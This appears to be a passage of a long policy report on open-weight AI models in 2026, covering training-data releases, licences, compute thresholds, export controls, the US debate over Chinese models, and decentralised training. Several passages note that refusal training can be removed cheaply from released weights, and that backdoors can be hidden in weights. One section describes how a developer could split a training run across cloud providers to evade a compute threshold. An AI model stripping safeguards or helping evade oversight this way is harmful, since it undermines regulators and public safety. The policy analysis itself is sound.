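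Public and non-profit developers could partly fill such a gap. The final run for a model like the largest K2-Horizon costs only a few million dollars in chip time, and the K2 Team has published its method. But that method relied on text from Chinese open-weight models. Developers could use the same models again to train a successor, though those models would be increasingly out of date.

### What is missing when a developer releases only weights

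People can use a model's weights to change how it behaves, but the weights alone don't show why it behaves that way. If the model gives a wrong answer about medicine, users can't check whether the training text contained the same mistake. They also can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or questions the model saw in training. They can fine-tune the model to hide a fault, but they can't remove the text that caused it and retrain.

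Most releases leave users in this position, including the sixteen that Mozilla examined in August 2026, none of which came with its full data recipe. K2-Horizon, which came out three months later, shows what a fuller release can include:

| Published training data | Size |
|---|---|
| Web pages and question-answer text | 5.29 TB |
| Mathematics | 4.46 TB |
| Code | 3.28 TB |
| Reasoning, planning, games and rewritten text | 8.37 TB |
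| Examples of following instructions | 0.16 TB |

The K2 Team also published the logs of 58 training runs and the code for every stage. Its 380 checkpoints work somewhat like the history of a software project, since a user can go back to an earlier state and continue in another direction. If each checkpoint is as large as the final weights of the same model, they take up about 64 terabytes, three times as much as the data. Storage on this scale needs a sponsor, and Ai2 (2026) announced in August that Hugging Face was roughly tripling the space for Ai2's models and data, to nearly 2 petabytes.

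With these materials, someone could remove a suspicious dataset and train a model without it. Pre-training the smallest K2-Horizon model again would cost roughly $40,000 to $60,000 in chip time, at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, depending on how much computation attention adds. The largest would cost millions of dollars. A programmer can often rebuild a program in minutes to see the effect of changing a line of source code, but no community could afford to retrain a large model for each proposed change to its training data.

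Tests on small models can partly predict whether a change will help larger ones. Four of the K2-Horizon models, from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and their errors fell along nearly identical curves once the team adjusted for size, so a change that helps the smallest has a fair chance of helping the others. Skills that appear only in large models would still have to be tested at that size, which is expensive.

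Even with this release, people can't reproduce the original training exactly, because regenerating the data for the later stages means using other models to write new examples, which will differ from the old ones.

### What the licences allow

The K2 Team released its models and most of its data under Apache 2.0, a common software licence that allows commercial use and modified versions as long as people keep the licence and copyright notices and mark what they changed. The web dataset has a Creative Commons licence that mainly requires credit.

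Kimi K3 has a modified MIT licence, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). Developers may download the model, change it, fine-tune it and run it on their own machines. The standard MIT licence requires little more than a copyright notice, so the modification is what matters to a business. The earlier Kimi K2 licence added one condition, that products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, display the model's name prominently. K3's conditions for large companies may be different.

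Other licences restrict what people may do with a model. The Gemma licence in Laufer and colleagues' data, which Google wrote for its own open-weight models, forbids some uses, including generating sexually explicit content. Anyone who passes on a modified version must include the agreement. The open-source definition doesn't allow a licence to exclude a field of use, so a model with these terms isn't open source even if its developer publishes its training data.

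Many people who publish modified models don't keep the original terms. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of a model and the one it came from, and the licence differed in 15% of them, or about 48,000 cases. The usual change was from a restrictive licence to a freer one. For example, people most often replaced Gemma's terms with Apache 2.0 or MIT. Some of these changes may break the original agreement, and a company that relies on a modified model's stated licence could be bound by conditions it has never seen.

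## What do these facts mean for rules on AI?

Governments can find the companies that train the largest models, because few organisations have enough chips. They have much less control over finished weights, which anyone with a copy can duplicate in hours and nobody can recall.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. A similar letter to Moonshot AI couldn't withdraw Kimi K3, because other people have its weights on their own computers.

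### Thresholds on training compute

A compute threshold limits a rule to models trained with more than a certain number of operations. Kryś and colleagues explain that compute is a rough proxy for capability, so a threshold lets lawmakers aim at the riskiest models. Lawmakers can also apply a threshold before training starts, when a developer knows how much compute it plans to use but has no model to test.

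The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a little under half of GPT-4's estimated training compute. At the prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assume, that much compute costs $12 million to $56 million. The table compares the threshold with estimates for several models:

| Model | Training compute, in FLOP | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | about 4 × 10^25 | 4 times |
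| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.2 × 10^25 | 2.2 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B (2026) | 2.4 × 10^24 | 24% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B (2026) | 6.5 × 10^23 (a guess) | 6.5% |

All four models below the threshold are better than GPT-4, which is above it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is so close that the counting method determines which side it falls on. The formula 6ND leaves out attention and post-training, and another 3% of compute would put the model above the threshold. Kimi K3 is probably above it. With 104 billion active parameters, it would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens, roughly half the 33 trillion DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro.

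A fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. As training methods improve, the models just below it become more capable. As chips improve, more developers can afford to cross it. If a dollar buys 38% more computing each year, the price of 10^25 FLOP halves in a little over two years. Raising the threshold would exempt the new developers but also even more capable models, while lowering it would cover more of both.

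Developers of reasoning models now rely more on post-training, so a compute threshold that counts only pre-training can miss much of what makes a model capable. A law that counts all training has to define whether that includes the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning.

The compute used to make a distilled model is even harder to count. One pass of distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model takes about 1/13,000 of the EU compute threshold, not counting the compute used to train the two original models. A regulator could ask the distilled model's developer to include the teacher model's training compute, but the developer may not know that figure, and one that used the teacher's answers without permission is unlikely to report it.

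Compute thresholds can still identify the largest training runs. GPT-4.5's estimated chip-hours come to about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, far above any model in the table. Thresholds are a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, but they don't reliably show whether a model is safe.

Recent US proposals put more weight on examining the models themselves. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a duty of care and the government the power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. The White House planned a voluntary review of advanced models in August, but it would exempt cheaper open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption spares small developers, but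 price is a poor measure of a model's capabilities.

### Controls on unreleased weights

A developer that wants to keep control of a model has to keep its files from leaking. Their size helps a little, because sending Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes at 10 megabits per second would take about two weeks. Text takes up roughly 4 bytes per token, so the same connection could carry about 300,000 tokens per second to customers. A company could in principle limit the traffic leaving its servers without slowing its service, which would give it time to notice a theft.

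Such a limit doesn't stop people who are allowed to have the files from leaking them. LLaMA leaked about a week after Meta began offering it to approved researchers.

A rival can also learn from a closed model without access to its weights. In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT models. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration treats small-scale or authorised distillation as normal, but calls it theft when a company does it on an industrial scale with fraudulent accounts or in breach of a provider's terms. Investigators can look for fraudulent accounts because they leave records, but it is much harder to establish how much of one model's ability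 came from another.

Developers have also tried technical defences. To make its model's reasoning harder to extract, Anthropic stopped users from editing the history of a conversation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*).

Export law is the other way to control weights. Reason reported at the time that a January 2025 Commerce Department rule required licences to export the weights of closed models above a compute threshold. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post, gives the threshold as 10^26 operations, roughly double what the most advanced models of the time had used. At Denain and Wu's prices, a run of that size costs $120 million to $560 million. Even if Kimi K3 were closed, the rule would almost certainly not have covered its weights, because the model would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

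The rule also exempted published weights, and therefore every open-weight model. The post calls the rule largely symbolic for this reason. It seems odd to exempt weights that nobody can get back while controlling those a company is guarding, but a licence can't do much about files that are already public. To control open release, the government would have to intervene before publication, which is a far greater power. The government later withdrew the rule.

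The June 2026 order to Anthropic went further in one respect, because it covered the use of a model whose weights never left the company. Harvard Law Review calls it unsettled whether a provider exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. The department reversed its decision, but Lawfare says the lost trust of users abroad will be hard to regain. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free of export-control risk. The order also gave people a reason to prefer open models, and the American contractor Palantir advised customers to use open weights so that they could "control their fate".

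### The debate in Washington over open weights

US officials have twice considered and dropped broad measures against Chinese open-weight models. In 2025, the Commerce Department looked at putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would have barred US access to their technology without a licence. Others proposed a security advisory, supply chain rules, and an order making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for breaches. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation stopped all of these.

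Kimi K3's release in July 2026 revived the idea. Senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly pushed for restrictions on national security grounds. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against the restrictions, fearing that the two companies would lock in their lead. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the fight was mostly about money and market power.

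Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter from that month in favour of open weights. NVIDIA's copy lists 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM and Mozilla. They asked for targeted legal and commercial frameworks instead of "sweeping restrictions" on techniques that AI developers rely on.

Willison (2026) pointed out that Anthropic did not sign. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open weights. He wanted to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The required tests could still keep some models from being published, even without a ban.

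The administration turned to making American models more competitive. By mid-October, it had not added any Chinese developer to the Entity List over distillation, but it had restricted what the government itself may use. *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security order that banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies. Senator Tom Cotton had asked for a ban that covered all Chinese models and also applied to government contractors.

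On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. The committees had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese models. The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

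They expect models to be harder to remove than equipment, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without mentioning where it came from. A large share of derived models have changed licences or poor descriptions, which supports this view. But a business that rents an open-weight model through a hosting service can often switch to another model without replacing any equipment, though it has to test its products again.

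*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations: an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairmen accept that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on both price and performance. If Congress barred Chinese models before the United States had one, the affected companies would have to pay more or accept weaker models.

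### What restrictions could achieve

Two worries in this debate call for different rules. One is that American organisations will come to depend on models with hidden faults, or on suppliers who later change the terms. The chairmen note that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Rules on what agencies and contractors may use address this worry fairly directly. Cotton argues that such rules are needed because audits of a model offer only "limited assurances" against backdoors, meaning harmful behaviours hidden in the weights.

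The other worry is that criminals or hostile governments will misuse the models. A ban on American use would do very little to stop them because, as Amodei says in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* adds that a ban on weights anyone can download would be nearly impossible to enforce. The government could punish a cloud company that hosted Kimi K3, but it couldn't find every private copy.

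The US government also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model. Zhipu was already on the US Entity List when it released its latest model, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has called the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. Chip restrictions may slow such companies, but they take effect years before a release and can't target a particular model.

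The government does have power over American developers, but a law requiring a licence to publish weights might conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building protections for speech into any licensing system either way. If only American companies had to withhold their weights, users who wanted open models would have even more reason to choose Chinese ones.

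A middle course is to test models instead of banning them by country. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that models from any country should have to pass tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before their developers can sell them in the United States. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, objects to any agency for such testing. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he predicts that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would gain an advantage because it would not adopt the same constraints. His point about delay is stronger for closed models than for open ones. A few weeks of testing is more useful before an open release, which is final, than before the launch of a closed model, which the company can still correct. But if a foreign developer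 published a model that had failed the tests, the most regulators could do is keep it out of legitimate products.

### The case for open release, and the case against

Supporters of open weights point first to the people who would otherwise have no suitable model. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal. These are strong examples of the value of open models, but they don't show that the most powerful ones should be open. A rule that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would not affect a cassava app. Amodei himself calls models without such abilities a public good.

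Open weights also let outsiders study a model without asking its developer. They can examine its internals, test it as often as they like, and repeat one another's results on a version that never changes. Developers of closed models can provide some of the same benefit by inviting outside testers, but then the company decides who gets access and for how long.

Open-weight models put pressure on prices because anyone can host them, and Sacks accuses the leading closed-model companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open rivals. The House chairmen reply that Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing, and that they will raise prices once customers depend on them. DeepSeek has already raised its prices once, but its customers, unlike those of a closed model, could move to another host.

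Some people value open models mainly because they spread power. Kryś and colleagues mention the argument that cheap, collectively owned AI could protect people and countries from losing economic and political influence. The counterargument is that power also depends on chips as well as weights. Whoever has the most chips can run the most copies, so open release spreads access more evenly than influence. Amodei worries more about authoritarian governments having stronger models than those built in the United States, and an open release would give those governments the same files as everyone else.

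The first argument against open release is that people who have a model's weights can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests. The House chairmen put the cost of doing this to Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars of computing. People misuse closed models too, as the fraudulent accounts used for distillation show, but a company can close an account when it notices misuse, while nobody can cut off access to a private copy.

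How much this matters depends on the size of the model. Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing weights doesn't spread a capability as widely as it seems, because running a large model at scale takes specialised chips, which are mostly in data centres. Authorities could therefore act against abuse through hosting companies. This approach works better against large operations than small ones. Someone could rent enough chips to run Kimi K3 for $64 an hour, and home hardware catches up with the frontier within about two years.

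A developer can't undo the release of a model that turns out to be dangerous. If a government restricts a model that turns out to be harmless, it can lift the restriction later, though some research and business will have been lost. This difference is a good reason to test models before releasing them, but not to restrict every model, because the losses from holding back harmless ones also add up.

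### How much risk do open models add?

The harm an open model makes possible has to be compared with the harm people could do without it. Kryś and colleagues recommend this "marginal risk" approach. An attacker without the newest open model still has older ones, ordinary hacking tools and perhaps a false account with a closed provider.

The best evidence concerns cyberattacks, and most of it measures what models can do rather than the harm they have caused. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyberattack ability (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). A joint British and American test that month found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than other frontier models. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete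 exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

The House chairmen conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their example of a five-month gap fits the British estimate of four to seven months, so the gap may not have shrunk. But a model five months behind the frontier can now do serious damage, so the same gap protects people less than it used to.

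The chairmen also cite breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, which happened within days of each other in late September and early October. Public reports say the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is good evidence that attackers use open-weight models, but it doesn't show that the attack would have failed without one. Showing that would require evidence that other tools couldn't have done the same work at a similar cost.

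A lag of a few months between closed and open models is useful if defenders use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them with open models. Defenders can also run open models on confidential systems, and the companies that lobbied against restrictions argued that open models speed up cyber defence. Amodei doubts that biology would work this way. He worries that a capable model could help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He also writes that testing before release should settle such questions, not assumptions.

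### What internet training would do to monitoring

Every rule on training assumes that somebody can find the training run. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways of spreading a run over many places. In distributed training, one organisation links several of its own data centres. In decentralised training, many people contribute computers over the internet without a central organisation coordinating them.

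Distributed training changes little for regulators. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that only around a dozen companies own data centres that could together supply the compute for a frontier model. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the publication that fears of losing track of these companies are overstated. Governments can track large chip purchases, cloud companies know which customers rent the most computing, and laying fibre between sites is hard to hide.

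But the same methods could help someone evade a threshold. A developer could divide one run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small job, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. In ordinary training, constant traffic between the sites would reveal the split, but the participants in INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A dishonest developer could lengthen or vary that interval to hide the pattern. To catch this, cloud companies would have to check who their customers are and share information with one another, and Kryś and colleagues find that work on such checks is not keeping pace.

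Authorities would also have no single way to shut down fully decentralised training. The participants' computers would coordinate among themselves, so if some were shut down, the rest would carry on. Kryś and colleagues add that no project had reached that stage when they wrote in 2025. The largest runs since then have still had identifiable companies behind them, and it is hard to buy large numbers of servers like those used for Covenant-72B without being noticed.

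Reinforcement learning could weaken this kind of oversight sooner than pre-training does, because its participants exchange less data. Transformer reports that a shift towards reinforcement learning might remove the need for huge sites and new fibre, though Epoch AI's Ege Erdil cautioned that researchers understood this kind of training less well.

Kryś and colleagues think export controls on chips still matter, because training over the internet needs at least as many operations as training in a data centre. They suggest that these controls could also cover memory speed and the equipment that connects chips within a server. They think governments may not need to intervene at all if decentralised projects stay well behind the frontier and defences improve. Decentralised projects also have benefits, such as letting people train on private data without handing it over.

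Epoch AI expects projects that train models over the internet to limit which models regulation can affect, even if those projects stay behind the frontier this decade. This applies to rules whose enforcement depends on training taking place in large data centres. Such rules could still work for the largest models but would become less effective for smaller ones.

Training Covenant-72B took about one twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that combining known methods could support a training run over the internet of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A project of this kind could therefore cross the EU's threshold long before it came near the frontier.
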